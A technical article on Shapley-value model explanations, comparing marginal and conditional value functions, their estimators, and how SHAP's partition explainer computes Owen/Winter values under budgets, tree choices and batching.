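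A developer could exploit the difference between marginal and conditional Shapley values. Suppose the other inputs together determine a person's gender. The developer can then replace gender in the model's formula with a function of those inputs. Gender's marginal Shapley value drops to zero, although the model's output for every real person stays the same.

Frye and colleagues tried a version of this on US census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. The average marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values stayed similar.

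This experiment supports using conditional values to check for hidden bias, but they cannot show where a bias comes from. They would also give sex some credit in a model that uses only occupation, if occupation is correlated with sex. An auditor who needs to know whether sex is one of the model's inputs should use the marginal values or read the formula.

Frye and colleagues also built a test with a known answer. Each data point had 20 inputs, which were noisy readings of one hidden number, 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of the points, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite number. An isolation forest, an outlier detector made of decision trees, classified all the points correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five largest values to the first five inputs. The marginal explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when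 there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

The masker caused most of these failures by creating outliers of its own. When it combined visible readings of 1 with hidden inputs from a row of 0s, the detector often flagged the mixture even if none of the five deviant inputs was visible. But the conditional version had an advantage it lacks in practice, because Frye and colleagues had generated the data themselves and could draw hidden inputs from the true conditional distributions.

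They also show that if a classifier's output equals the true probability of a label, then $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the probability of the label given the visible inputs alone. The Shapley values then describe how informative the inputs are about the label, whatever the classifier does internally.

They checked this on survey data, using a random forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten inputs and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the average conditional values of the single forest trained on all ten inputs. The path-dependent mode of TreeSHAP roughly followed the marginal values instead.

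### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the marginal and conditional versions are legitimate answers to different questions. The marginal version is "true to the model" because it credits only the inputs that the model uses, while the conditional version is "true to the data" because it spreads credit over inputs that carry the same information.

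Their example for the marginal version is a bank customer who wants to know what to change after the bank refuses a loan. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, then set the top ten in each ranking to their means, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost certain in advance. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the inputs, so an input's marginal value is exactly how much the log odds fall when that input is set to its mean.

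To illustrate the case for conditional filling, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley value recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by marginal Shapley value. A researcher choosing genes for further tests would want correlated genes to get credit even if the Lasso dropped them.

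But Chen and colleagues found a faster way to get this benefit. They fitted an Elastic Net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated inputs, and explained it with marginal values. This also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

They also show that conditional values depend on which inputs the explanation includes. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. They then added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model. Body mass index received conditional credit because it correlates with the other inputs, and their credit fell.

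### Objections to both versions

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They object that the marginal version has the extrapolation problem Hooker and Mentch described. They give the example of a model whose third input is the product of the first two. When the third is hidden and the other two are visible, almost every replacement breaks this relation. They also cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but appear unbiased on the mixtures that KernelSHAP creates.

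Their objection to the conditional version is that adding a copy of an input changes the credit of all the inputs, even those unrelated to the copy. We can see this in the three-input example, where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$. If we drop $x_2$ from the explanation, only two players remain, with $v(\emptyset)=1/4$, $v(\{1\})=v(\{3\})=1/2$ and $v(\{1,3\})=1$. The conditional values compare as follows:

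| Players | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/12 |
| $x_1$, $x_3$ | 3/8 | – | 3/8 |

With the copy $x_2$, $x_3$ is the most important input, and without it $x_1$ and $x_3$ are equal. The copy splits the credit of $x_1$ and also reduces it, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ together get 1/3, less than the 3/8 that $x_1$ gets without the copy. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore reach different results. The problem matters for images because many pixels nearly duplicate their neighbours and the number of pixels depends on the camera.

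Chen and colleagues' proposal to use the two versions for different purposes doesn't fully answer these objections. A user may well want to know which inputs the model relies on when it processes real data. The marginal version is calculated partly from the model's outputs for unrealistic data, and the conditional version may credit inputs the model doesn't rely on.

Two further proposals change the value function. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) makes it depend on both the model $f$ and the probability density $p$ of the data. In its version of the dummy axiom, an input must get zero credit only if neither $f$ nor $p$ changes with it. The ignored coin $x_2$ can therefore get credit, because changing it alone would produce an impossible input and so change $p$. Under the paper's version of the efficiency axiom, the credits add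 up to the difference in $f(x)\,p(x)$ between the input and a reference, which is harder to interpret than a difference in predictions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in hidden inputs as if someone had intervened to set the visible ones, so the result depends on which inputs cause which.

### Estimating the conditional values

If the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, there is a formula for the expected hidden inputs:

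$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S} \mid x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - \mu_S).$$

Here $\mu$ contains the inputs' means, and $\Sigma$ their variances and covariances. Suppose height has a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, weight has a mean of 75 kg and a standard deviation of 15 kg, and their correlation is 0.5. If the visible height is 195 cm, the expected weight is $75 + 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{15}{10} \cdot 20 = 90$ kg. The masker then draws weights around 90 kg with a standard deviation of 13 kg, whereas the marginal masker would draw them around 75 kg.

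*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* sorts the available estimators into six classes. Apart from the independence method, they all try to account for dependence:

- Parametric methods assume a particular form of distribution, such as the normal one above. A Gaussian copula lets each input have a distribution of any shape and uses the normal distribution only to describe how the inputs depend on one another.
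- Empirical methods average over training examples that resemble the explained input in its visible values, and give closer examples more weight. If the tolerance is so wide that all examples count equally, the result is the independence method again.
- Generative methods train a model, such as a variational autoencoder, to produce hidden values that fit the visible ones.
- Separate regression trains one model per coalition to predict $f(x)$ from the visible inputs alone.
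- Surrogate regression trains a single model for all coalitions. Its inputs are the visible values, zeros in place of the hidden ones, and a marker for each input that shows whether it is hidden.

The regression methods estimate the conditional expectation directly, without filling in hidden inputs. This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction with the lowest squared error.

In the study's experiments, parametric methods were the most accurate when their assumption about the distribution was correct or nearly so. For unknown distributions, the study recommends either a generative method or a regression model of the same form as the model being explained. Regression methods are often slow to train but explain each prediction quickly, while methods that sample the hidden values need less preparation but more time per prediction.

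Olsen and Christensen confirm the first of these findings in a simulation with eight normally distributed inputs, whose true Shapley values they could compute. The parametric methods had the smallest errors because they assumed the right distribution. These methods were much less accurate when the inputs followed a Burr distribution instead. The pre-trained network TabPFN did better than simpler regression models, which could not capture the interactions between inputs.

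The R package shapr, which grew out of the work of Aas and colleagues, computes conditional Shapley values for tabular data. Aanes (2026), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, compares two of its procedures. One fits a regression for every coalition, and the other adds coalitions until the estimated error is small enough. When all the regressions are linear, Aanes fits them jointly, which cut the computing time from hours to minutes or seconds. In one case study, this method fitted more than two million regressions within minutes, but 21 inputs already have about two million coalitions. Linear regression also gives the correct $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ only if the expected prediction is a linear function of the visible inputs.

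### Exact dependencies

Some dependencies are exact, so an explainer can respect them without estimating a distribution. In a bank's database, for example, an applicant's age may determine a "life stage" of young, middle or older. *RelShap* extracts such rules from the structure of a database, from the query that produced the training table, or from the table itself. It then allows only replacements that obey them.

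In its example, a 35-year-old applicant was refused a loan. KernelSHAP ran the model on impossible applicants, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" life stage, and gave life stage the largest value, about 0.23. When the rule linking age and life stage was enforced, life stage got exactly zero and age got the largest value.

*RelShap* also tests a model whose output for possible applicants depends only on whether they are over 50. For impossible applicants, the model adds a term that depends on life stage. KernelSHAP violated the rule in 31.8% of coalitions, and it ranked life stage above age more often as the added term grew stronger. The violation rate was 4.8% with an estimated conditional distribution and 5.1% with ManifoldShap, which keeps replacements within an estimated data manifold. Both methods still ranked life stage first for a substantial fraction of applicants. RelShap had no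 violations and always ranked age first.

Across nine datasets, standard estimators created inputs that violated at least one rule in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of coalitions on average. Impossible inputs are therefore common when these estimators are used on tables from databases. These figures don't measure the harm, which depends on the model's output for those inputs.

RelShap treats the rules as correct, so a rule that holds only by chance in a small table would distort the explanations. Its developers have not tested the explanations on people. It also does not settle the dispute over ignored inputs. Each coin in the earlier example determines the other, so RelShap would infer $x_1$ from $x_2$ and give the ignored coin 1/4. RelShap has little to offer for photographs, because a pixel's neighbours make some colours likely but do not determine its exact value.

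### Images and learned surrogates

Most of these estimators fail on images. An empirical method needs training photographs that match the visible pixels, and none will match thousands of them. Separate regression would need $2^{784}$ models even for a 28 by 28 MNIST digit. A normal distribution for greyscale photographs of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion variances and covariances, and real photographs are far from normally distributed. The remaining options are generative models and surrogates, and Frye and colleagues tested both on MNIST digits.

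Their generative model is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each digit into 16 numbers and reconstructs it from them. A second encoder learns to infer the distribution of these numbers from the visible pixels alone. Sampling from this distribution and decoding the samples produces complete digits that fit the visible pixels. The classifier runs on many of these digits, and $v(S)$ is its average output.

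The surrogate is a second neural network that estimates $v(S)$ directly. In training, it receives a digit whose hidden pixels all have the value −1, which never occurs in the data. Its task is to reproduce the classifier's output for the complete digit. Frye and colleagues sampled the coalitions with the weights from Shapley's formula and trained the surrogate to minimise the squared error. One generative model can serve any classifier trained on the same data, while each classifier needs its own surrogate. But the surrogate needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision, and it was more accurate on all four datasets:

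| Dataset | Marginal filling | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The scores are again mean squared distances from the full prediction, so even a perfect estimate would not reach zero. For the drug data, Frye and colleagues could compute the best possible score, 0.0436, and the surrogate nearly reached it. For MNIST, marginal filling scored 0.0327 worse than the surrogate. Apart from sampling error, the mean squared gap between $v_{\text{marg}}$ and $v_{\text{cond}}$ is at least this large. The square root of 0.0327 is 0.18, which is large for class probabilities between 0 and 1.

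The conditional explanations clearly showed the digits' strokes and some important empty areas. The marginal explanations had weaker values scattered over the digit, mainly from coalitions in which most pixels were visible. With fewer visible pixels, the mixtures looked so little like digits that the classifier's output carried little information.

Frye and colleagues count the clearer pictures in favour of the conditional version. But their own result implies that conditional values for a very good classifier describe the data more than the classifier. Their MNIST classifier was 98% accurate, so an equally accurate one that relied on different parts of the strokes could get nearly the same picture.

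A surrogate only provides $v(S)$, so computing an image's Shapley values still requires averaging over coalitions. FastSHAP, a later method, trains another network to output all the Shapley values of an image in one pass. It fits this network with KernelSHAP's weighted regression, applied across many training images. ViT Shapley adapts the approach to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches and can run with some of them missing. The players are then patches instead of pixels, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-by-16 patches has 196 players.

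Conditional values can give credit to an input the model does not use, however quickly they are computed. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by their faces, and only a paw is visible in a photograph. A well-trained surrogate will raise its "dog" score, because photographs with such a paw usually also contain a dog's face. The paw then gets positive credit, although the classifier does not use paws.

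## How does the partition explainer compute its values?

The partition explainer, SHAP's default for images, uses the same masker but changes which coalitions of inputs it evaluates. It hides and shows inputs in blocks, dividing credit first between large blocks and then between the smaller blocks inside them. The rule for dividing credit comes from cooperative game theory on players who belong to fixed groups.

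### Players in fixed groups

Members of a political party usually join or leave a government together. Shapley's formula does not account for this, so it gives weight to coalitions that contain half of one party and a third of another. In 1977 the mathematician Guillermo Owen published a version of the Shapley value that takes the groups as given and applies Shapley's rule twice. The groups first divide the total, each acting as one player. The members of each group then divide its share, using only coalitions in which every other group is either completely present or completely absent.

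Suppose there are $m$ groups and player $i$ belongs to a group $G$ with $g$ members. The Owen value of $i$ is

$$\sum_{H}\;\sum_{S \subseteq G \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}} \cdot \frac{1}{g\binom{g-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(Q_H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_H \cup S)\bigr].$$

Here $H$ runs over all sets of groups other than $G$, and $Q_H$ contains all the members of the groups in $H$. Both fractions are Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order of the members inside $G$. If each player is its own group, or all players are in one group, the formula reduces to Shapley's.

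The three-player game from the beginning shows the effect. Player 3 earns 14 alone, players 1 and 2 earn 18 together, and all three earn 25. Now put players 1 and 2 in a group. The group adds 18 if it comes before player 3 and $25-14=11$ if it comes after, so it gets 14.5. Player 3 gets $(14+7)/2 = 10.5$. For player 1's part of the 14.5, the calculation uses the same four contributions as before, with different weights:

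| Already present | Player 1's contribution | Shapley weight | Owen weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 7 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| player 2 | 7 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| player 3 | 7 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| players 2 and 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Player 1 gets 5.75 and player 2 gets 8.75. Without the group, the three values were about 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33. Grouping players 1 and 2 raises their values and lowers player 3's because player 3 adds little to the complete pair, and this contribution now has a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

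Equivalently, the Owen value is a player's average contribution over only those orders of arrival in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. In the three-player game, this leaves four of the six orders, excluding the two in which player 3 arrives between players 1 and 2.

The restriction removes many coalitions in larger games. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six players in the groups {1,2}, {3,4,5} and {6}. Player 1's Shapley value uses all 32 coalitions of the other five players, but its Owen value uses only eight. Players 3, 4 and 5 appear in these eight coalitions together or not at all, so the calculation never uses what player 1 adds to player 3 alone.

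### Groups within groups

Groups can contain smaller groups, as a party may contain factions. According to Rashid and colleagues, Owen's 1977 paper sketched this extension. The economist Eyal Winter worked it out in 1989, and the result is called the Winter value. It averages over the orders in which the members of each group, at every level, arrive consecutively.

SHAP's partition tree splits the inputs into two blocks, then keeps splitting each block in two until only single inputs remain. At every split, all the inputs in one block must be added before any in the other. A tree over $n$ inputs has $n-1$ splits, so it allows $2^{n-1}$ orders instead of $n!$. With eight inputs, it allows 128 of the 40,320 possible orders.

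Because each split produces only two blocks, the calculation becomes a short recursion. Let $T$ be a block that splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, which are siblings, and let $Q$ be the set of visible inputs outside $T$. For an input $i$ in $T_1$, its credit is

$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\,T_1).$$

The two terms differ only in whether the sibling $T_2$ is hidden or visible. The recursion starts with all inputs in $T$ and nothing in $Q$. It ends when $T$ contains only $i$, where the credit is the marginal contribution $v(Q \cup \{i\}) - v(Q)$. An input $k$ splits below the top therefore has $2^k$ contributions, and its value is their simple average.

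Rashid and colleagues derive this recursion from Owen's formula and report that they did not find it in the published literature. SHAP had already been using the idea for several years. Its *Release notes* (2026) list an alpha version of the partition explainer in August 2019.

SHAP's documentation calls the results Owen values. A contributor to SHAP's repository correctly pointed out that they are Winter values, because the groups are nested. SHAP's example notebook *Simple California Demo 2.0* now describes recursive Owen values as "also sometimes called Winter values". Owen and Winter values are the same when the tree has only one level of groups, as in the three-player game.

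The same contributor's CoalitionExplainer, part of SHAP since version 0.48.0 in June 2025, allows more than two blocks per split. The notebook tests it on a model that predicts California house prices from eight inputs. Without groups, it reproduced the exact Shapley values, and with the partition explainer's binary tree, it reproduced the partition explainer's values. The second match is good evidence that the partition explainer computes Winter values correctly when it can work through the entire tree. The default budget was large enough to do so here because eight inputs have only 256 coalitions.

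### Which axioms survive

Three of Shapley's four axioms still hold. Every split divides a block's credit completely between its two parts, so the values add up to the prediction minus the base value. An input that never changes $v$ gets a value of zero, because all its contributions are zero. Additivity holds because the values are weighted sums of $v$ and the weights don't depend on the model. Consistency, which Lundberg and Lee emphasised, also holds because no contribution has a negative weight.

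Symmetry holds only in a weaker form. Two siblings $T_1$ and $T_2$ get equal credit if $v(Q \cup T_1) = v(Q \cup T_2)$ for every context $Q$ that the tree allows. Inputs in different parts of the tree may get different credit even if the model treats them identically.

With symmetry weakened in this way, the axioms again allow only one division for a given tree. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer one tree to another, just as Shapley's theorem gives no reason to prefer one $v$ to another. A user of the partition explainer must therefore justify two choices, the masker and the tree.

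With grouped values, a block's members together receive exactly what the block would receive as a single player in the same tree. Shapley values lack this useful property. In the three-player game, the Shapley values of players 1 and 2 add up to about 13.67, but a single player formed by merging them gets 14.5. With the Owen value, the total is 14.5 in both cases. Whether this property is enough to deal with correlated inputs depends on the masker, which still has to fill in the hidden blocks.

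### How the tree can change the values

One model in the earlier three-input example outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 1. For the prediction at (1,1,1), with hidden inputs set to 0, each Shapley value was 1/3.

Now use the tree {{1,2},3}. At the top, the block {1,2} adds 0 if input 3 is hidden and 1 if it is visible, so it gets 1/2. Input 3 also gets 1/2, by the same calculation. Inside the block, input 1 has four contributions:

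| Already visible | Contribution of input 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1/4 |
| input 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| input 3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| inputs 2 and 3 | 1 | 1/4 |

Inputs 1 and 2 therefore get 1/4 each. Input 3 gets 1/2 because it is alone on its side of the tree. If the tree had paired inputs 1 and 3 instead, input 2 would have gotten 1/2.

For any number of inputs, if the model needs all of them, an input $k$ splits below the top of the tree gets $1/2^k$. A balanced tree over eight inputs gives each of them 1/8, which is also the Shapley value. A tree that separates the eight inputs one at a time gives 1/2 to the first and 1/128 to each of the last two.

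The effect can be larger. Suppose the model outputs 1 if at least two of the three inputs are 1. The Shapley values are again 1/3 each. With the tree {{1,2},3}, inputs 1 and 2 get 1/2 each and input 3 gets 0. The explainer measures input 3's effect only when inputs 1 and 2 are both hidden or both visible, and in those cases input 3 adds nothing. It changes the output only when exactly one of them is visible. The zero therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores input 3.

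This example also contradicts the California notebook's explanation of why its grouped values were close to Shapley values. The notebook suggests that an input's attribution lies between two contributions that the explainer measures: the input's contribution with all the others hidden and its contribution with all the others visible. For input 3 both contributions are 0, but the Shapley value is 1/3. SHAP's *Exact explainer* example notebook compares the two methods on a model of personal income and concludes that they generally differ little for tabular data. The plots for its example are similar, and this may be common in practice, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

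The two methods do agree for linear models, as SHAP's documentation states. With the marginal value function, revealing an input changes a linear model's output by the same amount whatever else is visible, so it makes no difference how one weights the coalitions. The argument works for any additive model, but it has limits:

- For logistic regression, it applies to the log odds and not to the probability.
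- With a conditional value function, an input's contribution depends on what is already visible, even if the model is linear, so the values can differ.
- The explainer must split every block with nonzero credit down to single inputs, which it seldom does for an image.

### The algorithm

Applying the recursion separately to each input would repeat many model runs. SHAP's *_partition.py*, the explainer's source file, instead works through the tree once for all inputs. In a copy of the file from about 2022, the procedure is as follows:

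1. Run the model with everything hidden and with everything visible. The difference between the outputs is the credit to divide. Put the block of all inputs in a queue, with a weight of 1.
2. Take a block $T$ from the queue, together with its context $Q$ and weight $w$. Run the model on two new masked inputs, one showing $Q$ and $T_1$ and the other showing $Q$ and $T_2$.
3. Put four entries in the queue, each with a weight of $w/2$. They are $T_1$ with its sibling hidden, $T_1$ with its sibling shown, and the same two for $T_2$.
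4. When an entry contains a single input, add its weighted change in output to that input's value.

Two runs are enough for four entries because earlier steps already gave the outputs for $Q$ alone and for $Q$ with all of $T$. A "run" here means one masked input. If the masker averages over 100 background examples, the model processes 100 inputs per run.

Take the photograph with a "dog" score of 0.92 and a base value of 0.10, and suppose that the first split separates its left half from its right half. The score is 0.70 with only the left half visible and 0.20 with only the right half visible. The queue then contains four entries:

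| Block | Sibling | Score before and after | Change × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| left half | hidden | 0.10 → 0.70 | 0.30 |
| left half | shown | 0.20 → 0.92 | 0.36 |
| right half | hidden | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.05 |
| right half | shown | 0.70 → 0.92 | 0.11 |

The left half gets $0.30+0.36=0.66$ and the right half gets 0.16, which add up to 0.82. Later splits divide these amounts further but don't change each half's total. As the table shows, the same block can be in the queue more than once, with different contexts, and the explainer treats each entry separately.

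### The cost of a complete tree

Each split needs two runs and produces four entries. Let $a(d)$ be the number of runs needed to expand $d$ complete levels of a balanced tree. After the first split, each of the four entries needs $a(d-1)$ further runs, so

$$a(d) = 4\,a(d-1) + 2, \qquad a(0)=0.$$

Adding 2/3 to both sides gives $a(d)+\tfrac23 = 4\bigl(a(d-1)+\tfrac23\bigr)$. The quantity $a(d)+\tfrac23$ therefore starts at 2/3 and quadruples with every level, which means that

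$$a(d) = \tfrac23\,(4^d - 1).$$

| Levels | Blocks at the lowest level | Runs | Coalitions of that many blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 170 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 682 | about 4.3 billion |

The counts leave out the two initial runs, one with everything hidden and one with everything visible. Rashid and colleagues give the same recurrence, but their printed solution has $4^{d-1}$ instead of $4^d$, so it gives the count for one fewer level.

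They describe the number of runs as exponential in the tree's depth $d$, on the order of $4^d$, whereas SHAP's documentation describes it as quadratic in the number of inputs $n$. Both are correct, because a balanced tree with $d$ levels has $n=2^d$ inputs, which makes $4^d$ equal to $n^2$. The number of runs is $\tfrac23(n^2-1)$, so adding a level doubles the number of inputs and roughly quadruples the number of runs. The progress bar in the source file uses a total of $n(n-1)$ runs, which is too high. For 16 inputs, the total is 240 instead of 170.

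With four inputs in two pairs, the explainer uses 12 of the 16 coalitions, including the empty and the full one. It leaves out the four that show exactly one input from each pair. In general, it never splits two separate blocks in the same coalition.

The savings depend on how balanced the tree is. A split $k$ levels below the top occurs in $2^k$ contexts and needs two runs in each. In a tree that separates one input at a time, this adds up to $2+4+\dots+2^{n-1} = 2^n-2$ runs. With the two initial runs included, the explainer uses every coalition, as Shapley's formula does, but weights them differently than the formula.

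Even a quadratic number of model runs is too many for the pixels of a photograph. A roughly balanced tree over 50,176 pixels would need about 1.7 billion runs.

### Working within a budget

The explainer therefore stops early, at a limit set by `max_evals`, which is 500 by default in the source file. The two initial runs leave 498 evaluations, enough for 249 splits. That would cover four complete levels of the tree but not five. In a 224-by-224 photograph, four levels give 16 blocks of 3,136 pixels each. However, the explainer always expands the entry with the largest weighted change in output, so it can divide some parts of an image finely and leave others in large blocks.

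When the budget runs out, the entries left in the queue still hold credit. The explainer assigns this credit to the corresponding blocks and passes it down the tree, dividing it at each split in proportion to the number of inputs on each side. Every pixel in a block therefore gets an equal share of that block's leftover credit.

To see the effect on the photograph, suppose that the next split divides the left half into an upper and a lower quarter. With the right half visible, the score is 0.80 if we add the upper quarter and 0.30 if we add the lower one. With the right half hidden, the scores are 0.60 and 0.12. The values then depend on the budget as follows:

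| Budget | Upper left | Lower left | Each right quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.455 | 0.205 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.575 | 0.085 | 0.08 |

With a budget of 4, the explainer makes only the first split and divides the left half's 0.66 evenly between its upper and lower quarters. With a budget of 6, it also splits the left half's entry with the right half shown, because that entry has the largest weighted change, 0.36. The upper quarter gets 0.305 of this and the lower quarter gets 0.055. The left half's other entry is still whole, so its 0.30 is divided equally. With a budget of 8, the explainer splits that entry too, and the lower quarter's value falls to 0.085, about a quarter of its initial 0.33.

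The totals in every row add up to 0.82, so checking the sum cannot show whether the budget was large enough. A better check is to raise the budget and see whether the regions of interest keep their values. As the budget grows, the values approach the Winter values of the chosen tree, not the Shapley values of single pixels.

The refinement order can also hide detail. Suppose a block contains one part that raises the score by 0.3 and another that lowers it by 0.3. Showing the whole block doesn't change the score, so its entry has zero priority and may never reach the front of the queue. If it never does, both parts get a value of zero. A pale region in the resulting picture can therefore mean that the region had no effect, or that opposite effects inside it cancelled out.

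Rashid and colleagues call their pseudo-code conceptually equivalent to SHAP's explainer, but it orders its queue by weight alone. Because the weights halve at every level, it would finish each level before starting the next. The paper's main text instead describes splitting the block with the largest total credit. The difference does not matter for a complete tree, but it affects the result when the budget is limited.

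Batching has a similar effect in SHAP. To run the model efficiently, the explainer takes several entries from the queue at once, before it has the results of splitting any of them. A larger batch makes the search less selective, so two users with the same budget but different batch sizes may get different maps.

### The choice of classes

An image classifier usually has one output for each class, and the partition explainer can explain several outputs in the same run. It then uses a single queue for all of them. Each entry's priority is its weight times the largest absolute change across the requested classes. If the user requests no particular classes, the explainer uses the largest absolute change across all outputs.

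Suppose a photograph shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right. If the user asks only about "dog", the explainer will probably make most of its splits in the left half. If the user asks about both classes, it also uses much of the budget on the cat's side and divides the dog's side less finely. The "dog" map may then look different, even though the model, masker, tree and budget are the same. The difference disappears once the budget covers the entire tree. With the usual budget for an image, two maps can be compared fairly only if the user requested the same classes for both.

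### An option that halves the contexts

The source file also has an option called `fixed_context`, which evaluates each block with its sibling either always hidden or always shown. Each split then produces two new entries instead of four, and a complete tree over $n$ inputs takes $2(n-1)$ runs. But the siblings' separate contributions no longer add up to the credit of their block, because any interaction between them is missing or counted twice. The explainer corrects the total by assigning the difference to the block and spreading it over the block's members by size.

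For the model that needs all three inputs, with the tree {{1,2},3}, the settings give:

| Context | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sibling hidden and shown | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| sibling hidden only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| sibling shown only | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Only the top row contains the Winter values. In the middle row, no block changes the output while its sibling is hidden, so the full credit of 1 stays at the top of the tree and the explainer spreads it evenly. The resulting values equal the Shapley values only by coincidence.

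The 2022 copy uses both contexts by default, but an error trace on the *Partition explainer* page of an older edition of SHAP's documentation shows code that sets the option to "shown only". Old and recent versions of SHAP can therefore give different values for the same model, masker and tree. The current documentation lists the same main function with the same arguments as the 2022 copy, and the release notes up to version 0.52.0 (May 2026) list no later change to the refinement order or the handling of leftover credit. Anyone reproducing a map should still record the SHAP version, along with the tree, masker, budget, batch size and requested classes.

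## Does grouping correlated inputs remove the independence assumption?

When the partition explainer divides credit between groups of inputs, it shows or hides each group as a whole. SHAP's documentation concludes from this that if the tree puts tightly dependent inputs into one group, their correlations are "accounted for", in the sense that the group's total credit doesn't depend on what happens when the masker breaks the correlations inside the group. This claim doesn't cover how the total is divided among the group's inputs.

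Two other texts could easily lead a reader to believe that the partition explainer does not assume independence, though neither states this outright. *Shapley and Owen values for model output explainability* (2024), a tutorial from BBVA AI Factory, the data-science arm of a Spanish bank, criticises KernelSHAP for assuming independence and recommends Owen values instead for correlated inputs. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) states that the independence assumption does not hold for pixels and that SHAP now includes the Owen value to address this.

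The belief confuses the choice of $v$ with the choice of how to divide credit. The Owen value is a rule for dividing credit, and it works with any $v$. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) distinguishes marginal Owen values from conditional ones. For tabular data, the partition explainer normally uses SHAP's Partition masker, which fills hidden inputs from a background dataset, by default from at most 100 of its rows. The masker also stores the tree, but the tree doesn't affect the replacement values. The results are therefore marginal Owen values, based on the same $v_{\text{marg}}$ that KernelSHAP uses. The tutorial criticizes KernelSHAP for sampling hidden inputs marginally instead of conditionally, but its own code for the partition explainer also samples them marginally.

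### The three-input example with a tree

In the earlier three-input example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in real data, and the model's outputs $c$ for (1,0,1) and $d$ for (0,1,1) are arbitrary. We again explain the prediction for (1,1,1) with (0,0,0) as the reference, but now we use the tree {{$x_1$,$x_2$},$x_3$}.

Showing the pair leaves the output at 0 if $x_3$ is hidden and raises it from 0 to 1 if $x_3$ is visible. The pair gets the average of these two changes, 1/2, and $x_3$ gets the other 1/2. This calculation uses the model's outputs for (0,0,0), (1,1,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,1), which all occur in real data.

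To divide the pair's 1/2, the explainer must show one member without the other:

| Already visible | Contribution of $x_1$ |
|---|---|
| nothing | $f(1,0,0)-f(0,0,0)=0$ |
| $x_2$ | $f(1,1,0)-f(0,1,0)=0$ |
| $x_3$ | $f(1,0,1)-f(0,0,1)=c$ |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | $f(1,1,1)-f(0,1,1)=1-d$ |

The average of the four is $(1+c-d)/4$, and by the same calculation $x_2$ gets $(1+d-c)/4$. Here are the grouped values beside the Shapley values from before:

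| $c$ | $d$ | Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Grouped values of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1, −1, 1 | 5/4, −3/4, 1/2 |

The documentation's claim holds in this test. The pair's total is 1/2 in every row, whereas the two Shapley values add up to anything from 0 to 2/3. Grouping also stops the third input's value from depending on impossible inputs.

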